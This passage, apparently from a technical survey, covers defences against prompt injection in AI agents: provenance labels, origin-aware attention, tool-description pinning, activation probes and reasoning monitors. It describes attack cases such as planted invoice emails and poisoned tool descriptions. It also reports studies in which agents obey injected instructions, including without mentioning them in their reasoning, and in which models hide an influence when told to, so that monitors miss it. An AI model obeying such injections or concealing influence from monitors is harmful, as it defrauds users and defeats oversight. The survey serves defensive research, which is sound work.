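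This kind of protection can also block much harmless work. When Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. It also took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4 to 5 seconds for Agent-Sentry. They were testing a competitor, so their setup may not have been the best one for CaMeL. The 31.0% average also combines different kinds of task. Three of the seven agents come from AgentDyn, whose tasks are open-ended, and an earlier evaluation found that CaMeL completed none of those tasks. If CaMeL also failed all of them here, it would have allowed about 54% of harmless runs on the four AgentDojo agents.

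The poor result on open-ended tasks makes sense, because a planner that hasn't read the email can't plan for what it requires. This would matter much less to an accounts department that pays invoices the same way every month than to someone who asks an agent to handle whatever is in the inbox.

Fixed rules also depend on the honesty and care of the people who write them. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. If an administrator stops the constant approval requests by marking the shared invoice folder as trusted, the harness will treat altered invoices in that folder as trusted too.

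### Giving the model an origin signal

All of these systems keep the labels outside the agent's model, which receives its context as one sequence of tokens. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, instead build the labels into the model. The application labels each token with one of four origins: the developer's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input and other permitted content, or untrusted external content.

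The model uses the label in two places. When a token enters the model, its usual vector gets an addition:

input vector = token vector + α × origin vector

The model learns both the origin vectors and the strength α. The second change is to the attention score between two tokens:

attention score = usual score + B(origin of the token that is reading, origin of the token it reads)

Here B is a table of 16 numbers. Before the final stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set the entries of B to a large negative number where the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and to zero everywhere else. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so an entry of −10, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000.

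With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on four test sets, compared with 17–33% for the unmodified model. Fine-tuning on the same attack examples without the origin components also worked well, but attacks still succeeded 8.6% of the time on one set. Setting B to zero in the finished model raised the success rate to 68–90%, so nearly all of the model's protection comes from the attention penalty. Attack text optimized with full access to the model's weights succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% without a defence.

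The results are so good partly because the model can barely read the untrusted text. This is fine if that text contains only the attack, as in the training examples that Zhang and colleagues built, where the planted sentence was labeled untrusted and the document around it counted as permitted. A real application can trace a sentence to the email it came from, but can't identify which sentence in a document an attacker added. If it labels every email and attachment untrusted, the agent can't read the account number on a genuine invoice. If it labels them permitted, the penalty doesn't apply to any attack they contain.

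Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design also suppresses legitimate external content, and suggest using finer classes of origin. Their main test of usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because its general prompts don't depend on untrusted documents. On those prompts, a language-model judge preferred the modified Llama model's answers to the original's about half the time.

### Labels and memory

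Case 4 shows how a label can get lost. If the harness stored only the text of the agent's note, the record today lists the agent as the note's source, not the fraudulent email that led to it.

Most of the systems above would probably trust it. Agent-Sentry builds its graph from a single run, which starts with the current request, so the graph doesn't include the fraudulent email. Under its definitions, a tool that reads the agent's own notes would probably count as trusted, because the company controls the store. One of its features counts how many untrusted tools in a row a value has passed through, but the count resets to zero at the first trusted tool, so a number read from the notes would have a count of zero.

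PROVISO's definitions correctly count anything the agent writes after reading external content as external too. To apply this rule across sessions, the harness has to save a label and a list of sources with each note. The graph can then connect the old email to the note and the note to today's payment. When the company learns that the email was fraudulent, it can also use the graph to clean up, by finding every note derived from the email and every payment that used one of those notes.

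The harness still has to decide which sources to record for a note. If the agent read forty emails before writing it, the cautious choice is to list all forty, but then nearly every note in the store will soon be untrusted. The harness could instead ask the agent which sources it used, but the agent might be wrong or under the attacker's influence. Summaries raise the same problem, because when a harness has a model summarise a long context, one sentence may combine content from a trusted document and an attacker's email.

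If almost everything is labelled untrusted, employees will be asked to approve almost every action, and many will stop reading the requests, much as users of the GitHub agent switched to "always allow". The company therefore needs a way to change a label from untrusted to trusted, which security engineers call endorsement. For example, once an employee has confirmed a new account number by phone, the harness can mark that number as trusted for that supplier. Attackers would then target endorsement, because a single successful deception would permanently label a false number as trusted.

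### Compromised sources and altered records

Labels describe where content came from, but a trustworthy source can still supply false content. In case 2, the attacker got into the company's own shared folder. If the harness treats the folder as trusted, the graph shows no untrusted source behind the payment to the attacker. Agent-Sentry treats such files as untrusted and would probably refer the payment to the judge, but Sequeira and Iqbal warn that the judge won't reliably catch a convincing fake invoice, because the account number appears where an invoice would normally have one.

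The folder's version history might reveal the edit. But if the attacker used the stolen password of the clerk who normally handles invoices, the edit would appear under the clerk's name and look more ordinary.

An attacker may also change the records themselves, or change content after somebody has approved it. Engineers have several tools against this, and it's easy to expect too much of them:

| Tool | What a successful check proves | What it doesn't prove |
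|---|---|---|
| Hash | The content is the same as when someone recorded the hash | Who wrote it, or whether it was true |
| Digital signature | Someone with the signer's private key signed exactly this content | That the key wasn't stolen, or that the content is true or current |
| Pinned tool description | The description matches the approved version | That the approved version was safe, or that the tool does what it describes |
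| Append-only log | Nobody has changed the entries up to the last saved checkpoint | That the entries were true or complete |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the supplier told the company the invoice's hash by phone, the company could detect any later edit, but the attacker could replace both the invoice and a hash stored in the same folder.

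A digital signature also ties the content to a key. The supplier signs the invoice with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who edits the file can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. But the company has to know which public key belongs to the supplier, because a fraudster can register a domain that looks like the supplier's and send validly signed emails from it. A valid signature on an old invoice also doesn't show that the supplier still uses the same bank.

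Pinning uses a hash to detect the change in case 3, in which someone adds a sentence about a clearing account to the payment tool's description. When the company approves the tool, the harness saves a hash of the complete definition, including the descriptions of its arguments. It recomputes the hash each time the tool loads and withholds the tool if the two differ, so the new sentence would not reach the model without a fresh approval. Pinning can't help if the description was malicious when the company approved it, or if the attacker leaves the description alone and changes the program behind it. Tools also get legitimate updates, and an employee who approves each one without reading it would approve the attacker's change too.

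The timing of the check also matters. Rashidi points out that researchers study changed tools and check-then-use races separately, although both depend on whether something approved earlier has changed by the time the software uses it. For example, a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, meant that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. For a tool description, the harness should hash the exact text it is about to put into the context. If it hashes one copy and then downloads another, an attacker can change the description in between.

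An append-only log links its entries so that changes become visible. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company has to regularly send the latest hash, called the checkpoint, to a system the attacker can't reach. The company can also use the checkpoint to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which it can't do with the chain alone. Entries added since the last checkpoint remain unprotected.

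A protected log can still contain false entries. If an attacker persuades the agent to report the employee as the source of an account number, the log will preserve that false report. Wang and colleagues therefore treat how a record was produced and how well it is protected as separate properties. They found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering in the 71 works they reviewed. Because an agent can easily misreport its sources, the harness should write the log itself wherever it can, and the agent should have no tool that can edit the log.

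## What do the model's activations show when it reads an injected instruction?

A provenance log can show that an attacker's email was in the context when the agent made a payment, but not whether the model treated the planted line as an instruction to follow or as ordinary email text. Because that difference arises inside the model, several research groups have looked for it in the activations.

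### How a linear probe works

As a model processes its context, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. The list for the last token before the agent's reply can draw on everything earlier in the context, so researchers usually read it there. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

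The values h₁ to h_d are the activations, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training examples. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model has just read an injection.

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and −0.5, with weights 2 and 1 and a constant of −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5 the monitor would raise an alarm.

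To train the probe, developers label moments from agent runs as attacks or harmless. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for an attack and −log(1 − p) for a harmless moment. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the moment was an attack and 1.70 if it was harmless. A harmless moment with a high score therefore moves the weights strongly away from its activations.

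The probe uses whatever separates the two groups of examples, because this procedure doesn't define an injection. That difference depends on which examples the developers put in each group.

### Comparing activations before and after a document

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built an early probe of this kind, called TaskTracker, for assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. It looks at how much a document changes the model's activations:

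1. The software gives the model only the user's request, inside a prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. It saves the activations at the last token.
2. It does the same with the request followed by the retrieved document.
3. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second, which removes much of what is specific to the user's request.
4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or as containing an added task.

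The training documents were Wikipedia paragraphs, and the added tasks were harmless, such as trivia questions. The probes still detected malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.99 on all six models. An added task makes a document longer, so the researchers also tested longer clean documents to check that the probes weren't just detecting length.

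Another test used pairs of documents containing the same question. In one version, the text told the model to answer it. In the other, the question was part of the prose, such as a sentence saying that readers may wonder what the capital of France is. In a small model, Phi-3 3.8B, probes on two early layers barely separated the versions (AUROC 0.58 and 0.62), but probes on later layers reached 0.99 or more. So the later layers carry information about how a sentence is meant as well as what it is about. The test didn't include commands meant for a human reader, which are common in office email.

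On a harder private collection with long documents, other languages and synthetic emails, TaskTracker scored 0.934 without retraining, compared with 0.728 for Prompt Guard and 0.959 for a commercial classifier. TaskTracker was designed for a request followed by documents, but an agent reads many tool outputs between its own actions.

### Tracing a tool call to a tool description

A probe score doesn't identify which text caused an action. AgentWatcher tries to do this by using attention to pick out suspicious excerpts. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to examine tool descriptions, which most of the checks covered so far ignore.

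In the attack studied, someone offers a tool whose description tells the agent to read the user's private login key before creating a directory. The agent follows this instruction using its ordinary file-reading tool and never calls the attacker's tool. A record of tool calls would therefore show only calls to legitimate tools.

MindGuard works like this:

1. The software divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. It also divides the agent's call into the choice of tool and the argument values.
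2. It combines the attention weights from all layers, giving the middle layers the most influence. It removes "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention from everywhere regardless of their meaning.
3. For each source and each part of the call, it adds up the squared attention weights. Squaring stops many tiny weights from looking like a strong influence. A thousand weights of 0.001 add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.001.
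4. For each tool that the agent did not call, it computes:

anomaly ratio = influence of that tool's description / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and names the tool.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models, two of them both with and without written reasoning. They report average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more attacks. It was 94–99% when the harmless calls came from contexts without a poisoned description, and 82–98% when those contexts contained one that the model had ignored. The second test is more informative because every context contains an attack, so the detector has to distinguish attacks that affected the call from those that didn't. In the first test, the harmless calls also came from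 a different dataset, whose tool lists may differ in other ways. MindGuard identified the right tool for 95–100% of the attacks it caught.

However, the ratio doesn't fit case 3, where the new sentence about a clearing account is in the description of the payment tool, which the agent does call. That description's influence belongs in the denominator, so a stronger attack makes every other tool look less suspicious. Wang and colleagues exclude calls to the poisoned tool from their study, arguing that permission systems can handle them. MindGuard would have a better chance if the sentence were in the description of another tool, such as a calendar tool. The ratio also leaves out earlier tool outputs, so it doesn't cover the planted email in case 1. A company could add a rule for that using the same attention measurements.

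### Exposure in longer agent runs

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of probes in agents. It covers eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The team ran them on AgentDojo with four system prompts and six attack wordings, completing about 15,000 runs for Kimi-K3 and about 61,000 for each of the other models.

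A moment just before the agent's next step is labeled positive if the latest tool output contains injected text, whether or not the agent later obeys it. All other moments in these runs are labeled negative.

The team trained the probes on two attack wordings, two system prompts and two of AgentDojo's four applications. The strictest test used only applications, wordings and prompts absent from training. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions in the activations averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The team picked each model's best layer by its score on this same test, so the best probes' scores are slightly inflated.

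The probes needed little training data. One for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.91 with 256 examples, and one for GLM-5.2 reached 0.94 after training on a single combination of application, wording and system prompt. The Qwen3-8B probe also transferred to two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, with an AUROC of 0.965, and to a Chinese version of AgentDojo with 0.94. When another language model rewrote the injections until they fooled the agent, without trying to fool the probe, AUROC was 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4.

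### Obeying an injection despite the signal

An agent can obey an injection even when its activations clearly distinguish the moment it reads one from other moments. Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task in 24% of the runs where it read an injection, while GLM-5.2 did so in 0.4%. Yet exposure to an injection was slightly easier to predict from Qwen3-8B's activations (AUROC 0.976) than from GLM-5.2's (about 0.95). Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action.

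GPT-5.4 judged 634 moments at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it, to find out where the agent goes wrong. In 31% of them, the agent's reasoning never considered the risk. In 47%, the agent considered the risk but failed to act on it properly. The agent rejected the injected task and took a safe next step in only 22%.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passed 0.5, the software started the agent's reasoning with a few sentences saying that the agent had just seen untrusted content, must not carry out tasks from it and should return to the user's request. The software did the same for the next three turns. The table shows the results for eight especially difficult attack settings and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. In the "always" columns, the software added the sentences at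 every turn.

| Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Always | Probe-triggered | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Always | Probe-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
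| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The added sentences stop most of the attacks whether or not a probe triggers them. The probe mainly reduces the disruption to ordinary tasks, and some models may not need it. With a fixed reminder attached to every tool output, attack success on Qwen3.5-27B fell to 0.1% and the model completed 89.0% of ordinary tasks, but 18.2% of attacks still succeeded on Qwen3-8B.

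Some attacks succeeded despite the added reasoning. In one run, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The agent began with the warning, went through the restaurants, chose one, and then sent an email for the attacker anyway.

### What else could the probe be reading?

Dong and colleagues also tried to identify what their probes respond to. They presented 128 statements to each model at the start of its reasoning and measured how strongly it preferred each statement to its opposite. They ranked the statements by how closely these preferences followed the probe's score and how well they predicted exposure. "Prompt-injection risk is present" never ranked first, and for Gemma-4 it ranked 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the top statement was that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a possible source of false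 alarms, since harmless emails and manuals contain many directives.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe against harmless content that resembled the attack. Their agent used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text, to browse recorded web pages. They drew a banner with a malicious instruction onto some of the screenshots, and a probe separated these from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Then they replaced the banner with harmless versions in the same place and style:

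| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe didn't distinguish malicious instructions from scrambled text, so the 0.998 can't be attributed to the instruction's meaning. The probe may still respond somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless one in 90% of the matched pairs. But there were only five harmless instructions and 20 test runs, and the scrambled banners kept some of the attack's typography.

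Li and colleagues also placed injections in the page's text and in tool outputs, where the probes scored lower, at 0.71 and 0.77. A classifier using only four numbers about each step scored 1.000, because one of those numbers was how much longer the step was than its clean version. That difference is always zero for clean steps and positive for injections in text. A monitor in real use wouldn't have a clean version to compare against, so the classifier isn't a practical detector, but its score shows a weakness in the test. The study is small, and the team added its controls after seeing the high AUROC.

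### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath examined the same problem in six text-only agents and trained their standard probe with Dong and colleagues' recipe. Their classifier based on positions and lengths uses seven numbers, including how many tool outputs the agent has read and whether the latest message is a tool output. Many negative examples in the standard data come from before the agent has read any tool output, so checking whether the latest message is one is enough to rule them out as attacks. The four position numbers alone reach an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, and adding the three lengths brings it to between 0.91 and 0.98.

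To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath compare each attack with other versions of the same moment. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker has inserted a request to send money to another account. The versions are:

- the **clean twin**, in which the agent opens the same file without the attacker's text;
- the **look-alike**, which keeps the attack's formatting, including the claim that the message comes from the user, but contains only a notice about a rescheduled meeting;
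- the **harmless instruction**, which asks a human reader to do something such as bring a laptop to a workshop;
- the **plain-text attack**, which keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting around it.

A good probe should flag both the original and the plain-text attack, but none of the other three. In applications it had seen in training, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. It still ranked attacks above their clean twins fairly often (AUROC 0.87), so it had learned something about the injected text. The AUROC for the seven numbers alone dropped to 0.65–0.75 in that comparison.

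### Training with matched negatives

The remedy is to train on such cases. For each attack with the chosen formatting, Kale and Vishwanath added two harmless examples, its clean twin and a look-alike, which they call matched negatives. They also added the plain-text version as an attack, and all other moments from runs without an attack as harmless examples. None of the probes were trained on harmless instructions.

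They also changed how the classifier is fitted, and the table shows the effect of this change separately from the effect of the new data. The last column uses a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counts only attacks that the agent obeyed. All figures are medians over the six models.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks flagged, strict threshold |
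|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 79% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 95% |
| **New applications** | | | | | |
| Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 80% |
| New classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 69% |
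| New classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 82% |

In familiar applications, the matched negatives remove most of the false alarms while barely reducing detection. The clean examples' position in the conversation matters. When Kale and Vishwanath added only clean twins to the standard data, false alarms on twins fell from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations lowered them only to 45%.

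Some of the improvement may be specific to AgentDojo, which reuses attacker accounts that a probe could partly recognise. The look-alikes in training also used only one kind of formatting. In familiar applications, the new probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two other attack formats, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data.

In new applications, false alarms stay low but detection becomes unreliable. At the default threshold, the new probe flags only 58% of plain-text attacks. When each model's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe caught from 31% of attacks (Qwen3.5-9B) to 96% (Qwen3-8B). For four of the six models, most misses were attacks that the agent rarely followed. For example, Qwen3-8B followed 7% of the attacks its probe missed and 21% of those it caught. The misses matter more for gpt-oss, which followed 21% of the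 missed attacks and 29% of the caught ones.

The new probe's practical benefit also depends on the threshold. Suppose 1% of tool outputs carry attacks and every alarm triggers a second check. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would trigger 315,000 checks per million outputs, and the new probe 74,000. At the strict threshold, which lies above the scores of most clean twins, both would trigger about 20,000. If a company sets the threshold using a new application's own harmless traffic, the standard probe flags more of the successful attacks (87% against 74%) for a similar number of checks. The new probe regains its advantage when harmless instructions are common in the traffic. If half of the normal outputs contain one, the new probe triggers 45,000 checks per million outputs and the standard probe 81,000. An accounts inbox, where almost every email contains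 a payment request, may be closer to this case.

### Can a probe transfer and still rely on a shortcut?

Dong and colleagues tried to address Li and colleagues' result. They reasoned that a probe relying on quirks of its training data should do much worse on unfamiliar data. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the probe's AUROC on the training data and on the strict test narrowed as they added training examples, which they took as evidence that the probe relied less on such quirks.

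This rules out shortcuts that exist only in the training data, but not shortcuts present in both datasets. All four AgentDojo applications share the same patterns of position and length, so a probe trained on two of them could use these patterns in the other two. The classifier with seven numbers did this, reaching 0.91 to 0.96 in applications it was not trained on.

The same doubt applies to some of the team's other results, because activations in another benchmark or language also reflect how far the conversation has got and how much the model has just read. The team found the signal even in versions of two Qwen models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions (AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.964), but position and length could account for part of that too. Comparing attacks with clean twins on InjecAgent and AgentDyn would show how much of the transfer comes from recognising the injection.

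The two papers' measurements don't conflict. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes also reach 0.97 to 1.00 when the harmless examples are other moments of attacked runs, and the AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 against clean twins confirms that activations carry information about the injected text. Their results refute the idea that a score near 1 means the probe has learned to recognise injections. They do less to undermine the probe-triggered defence, because Dong and colleagues measured its effect directly. A false alarm in that defence adds a few cautious sentences to the agent's reasoning, which disrupts the agent much less than stopping the task.

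### Exposure, compliance and harm

A probe could target exposure, the intention to comply, or harm. In case 1, the agent is exposed once it reads the attacker's email. It intends to comply if it is going to pay the supposed overdue balance, and harm occurs when the money reaches the attacker.

Exposure is the easiest of these to label, because researchers know where they placed the injections. But when a model usually resists injections, exposure is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. A perfect exposure detector on GLM-5.2 would raise alarms in about 250 attacked runs for every one in which the attack succeeded. A company could still learn from those alarms that someone is attacking it and which email to remove.

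Compliance is closer than exposure to what a company wants to prevent, but it is harder to predict. Dong and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-8B to predict whether an attack would eventually succeed. On held-out tests, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for exposure. One reason is that an agent chooses its words partly at random. The same context can lead to a payment in one run and a refusal in another, even though the activations before the reply begins are identical, so even an ideal probe reading those activations can only estimate the chance of a payment.

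A compliance probe may therefore work better after the agent has reasoned about its next step, but exposure is easiest to detect before the reply starts. In Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC for exposure fell from about 0.98 before the reply to 0.94 after the reasoning and 0.79 after the tool call.

It isn't clear how much an exposure probe also reveals about whether the model complies. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that activations changed about equally whether or not the model carried out the added task. But in Kale and Vishwanath's new applications, the probe ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with an AUROC of at least 0.96 when the agent obeyed. When it didn't obey, the AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.84 for three of the models. A plausible explanation is that text the model treats as an instruction leaves a stronger trace, though the obeyed attacks may also have been worded more forcefully.

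Harm depends on facts that may not be in the context, such as who owns the bank account in case 2. When those facts are missing, the observability bound applies regardless of the choice of label.

### Monitoring without the agent's activations

Probes and attention measurements need access to the model's internal computations, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. The provider could run the probe, or the company could feed the agent's transcript to a small open model and probe that model instead. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B transcripts from the other agents and found that a probe on Qwen3-8B detected exposure about as well as each agent's own probe. This requires an extra pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over the whole context.

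Such a probe measures how Qwen3-8B processes the text, which may differ from how the agent does. It can estimate exposure, but Qwen3-8B's activations provide less evidence about whether a different model will comply. Because the transcripts follow the same AgentDojo pattern, the probe could also be relying on conversation position and text length.

Kale and Vishwanath built a text filter that uses no activations, only weighted counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on standard data, but only 4% when trained with matched negatives. It separated attacks from clean twins about as well as the new probe or better, with an AUROC of 0.99. However, recurring attack phrases probably make AgentDojo easy for a filter that counts words.

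The word-counting filter did worse when the attacker dropped those phrases or the company moved the filter to a new application. In new applications, it flagged none of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while the probe flagged 58%. With the strict threshold carried over from the training applications, the filter caught 38% of the successful attacks and the probe caught 82%. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold from the new application's harmless outputs, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%. A company that can record a few hundred harmless runs of its own agent may therefore do as well with the filter as with the probe, at least against attacks that use familiar phrases.

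## What do the agent's written reasoning and actions reveal?

An activation probe can often detect that an agent has just read an injection, but it is worse at predicting whether the agent will obey it. The agent's intention becomes clearer when it reasons about its next step, and clearer still when it calls a tool. If the tool runs a program, the operating system carries out all the program's file and network operations, so a monitor at that level can record effects that are missing from the agent's log.

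### When does an agent settle on obeying?

In case 1, the agent reads the attacker's line about an overdue balance, writes some reasoning, and then either makes the extra payment or doesn't. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of that outcome is already fixed when the agent reads the line. They worked with AgentDojo runs:

1. The software replays a recorded run up to the step where the agent first reads the injected text, and checks that the rebuilt prompt matches the original exactly.
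2. The agent continues from there to the end of the task, usually four or eight separate times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
3. The team counts the continuations in which the agent obeys, which usually means that it makes a call containing one of the attacker's details, such as an account number.

If the agent always obeys from some starting points and never from the others, the reasoning made no difference to the outcome. The team measures this as:

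share fixed at reading = variance of p across starting points / [m(1 − m)]

Here p is the chance that the agent obeys from a given starting point, and m is the average of p across starting points. Suppose the agent obeys 90% of the time from half of the starting points and 10% of the time from the rest. Then m is 0.5, the variance of p is 0.16, and the share is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

A monitor that reads only the context, or only the activations before the reply begins, can explain at most a 0.91 share of the outcome when Qwen3-8B acts without written reasoning, and at most 0.62 when it reasons first. The share fell most when the injection was written to look like a message from the user, which left the agent with two requests that both looked legitimate. When the injection openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, the share on banking tasks fell only from 0.94 to 0.88.

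Reasoning didn't always make agents safer. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model.

The team then cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning off partway and sampled four new continuations from each cut. On banking tasks, the share of the outcome already fixed rose from 0.66 at reading to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.84 after half and 0.87 after 70%. So what the agent had written so far affected what it did next, rather than just justifying something settled earlier.

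### Can a monitor read the outcome in time?

A monitor can score well on pooled data just by recognising dangerous situations. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues compared obeying and resisting runs from the same starting point, where any monitor that ignores the reasoning has an AUROC of 0.5. They also estimated the best possible AUROC at each cut from how often the new continuations obeyed.

After 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, that limit was 0.78. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning did no better than chance. Across all the tests, these two weaker monitors fell significantly short of the limit in 15 of 15 comparisons. Three stronger monitors (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning) fell short in only 3 of 18. All of them had an advantage over a real monitor because their prompt included the planted instruction.

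The stronger monitors still needed a lot of text. On banking tasks, where the reasoning was typically 1,432 tokens long, they reached 0.81 to 0.82 only after 1,024 tokens. On Slack tasks, they reached 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 of about 834 tokens.

A monitor can't simply search the reasoning for a mention of the injection, either. In the banking situations where the agent sometimes obeyed the injection and sometimes resisted it, the agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it obeyed, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted.

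In some runs, the agent obeyed the injection without mentioning it. In one, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but had written nothing about a password or the injected text. Every chain-of-thought monitor scored this partial reasoning near zero, yet the agent then changed the password in the original run and all four continuations.

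A different method caught this case by sampling four continuations from the partial reasoning and asking a judge whether the tool calls in them follow a planted instruction. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method's AUROC stayed within 0.01 to 0.04 of the estimated limit, even though the judge wasn't told what the injection was. But each check requires generating four continuations and calling the judge four times. Continuations that last several turns also need a safe copy of the environment, or they would send real emails and payments. The evaluation used only stored runs, with 32 to 39 starting points per setting.

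These results also make many other detection figures less certain. With reasoning switched on, two runs of the same task gave the same result only 65–94% of the time. A benchmark that runs each attack once will therefore mislabel some situations, and developers may train and score monitors on those labels.

### Influence that doesn't appear in the reasoning

The password run is one example. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested the problem systematically with seven reasoning models. They gave each model a task, recorded its normal answer, and then added a detail that shouldn't matter but pushed the model towards a different answer. For example, a user choosing a flight might remark that people have criticised one airline's labour practices.

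In the implicit version, the detail appears without comment. In the explicit version, the prompt tells the model to act on the detail and hide that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5 was told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning and judged whether that detail had influenced the answer. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the model's behaviour had changed. In the last column, the system prompt also told the model to focus on the substance of the task.

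| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% (six of seven models) | not tested |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice task, the implicit influence was that the correct answers in the worked examples were all in the same position. The seventh model, Grok 3 Mini, was an exception, with a detection rate of 75%.

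Models told to hide an influence are easier to catch than models influenced by a passing remark, because they tend to write about the instruction while following it. A model influenced by a passing remark has no such instruction to write about.

The guidance column shows that, in the first task, telling the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing barely reduced how often the remark changed its choice, but removed most of the evidence of that influence from its reasoning. This should worry companies that run agents, because the instruction looks like a sensible precaution.

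Detection improved when the model had to connect several facts before the detail could affect its answer. On the everyday choices that the researchers could rewrite this way, the detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. The strongest models did not have to write the connections down until the chain reached 15 links, compared with six for most of the others.

These were single answers, not agent runs, and the details came from the prompt rather than from a tool. For the three Claude models, the monitor read summaries of the reasoning because the provider doesn't release the full text. Even so, false content without instructions probably affects an agent more like a passing remark than like an order. A planted review could sway an agent's choice of supplier, and the agent could then explain that choice entirely by price and delivery times.

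### What the user gets to read

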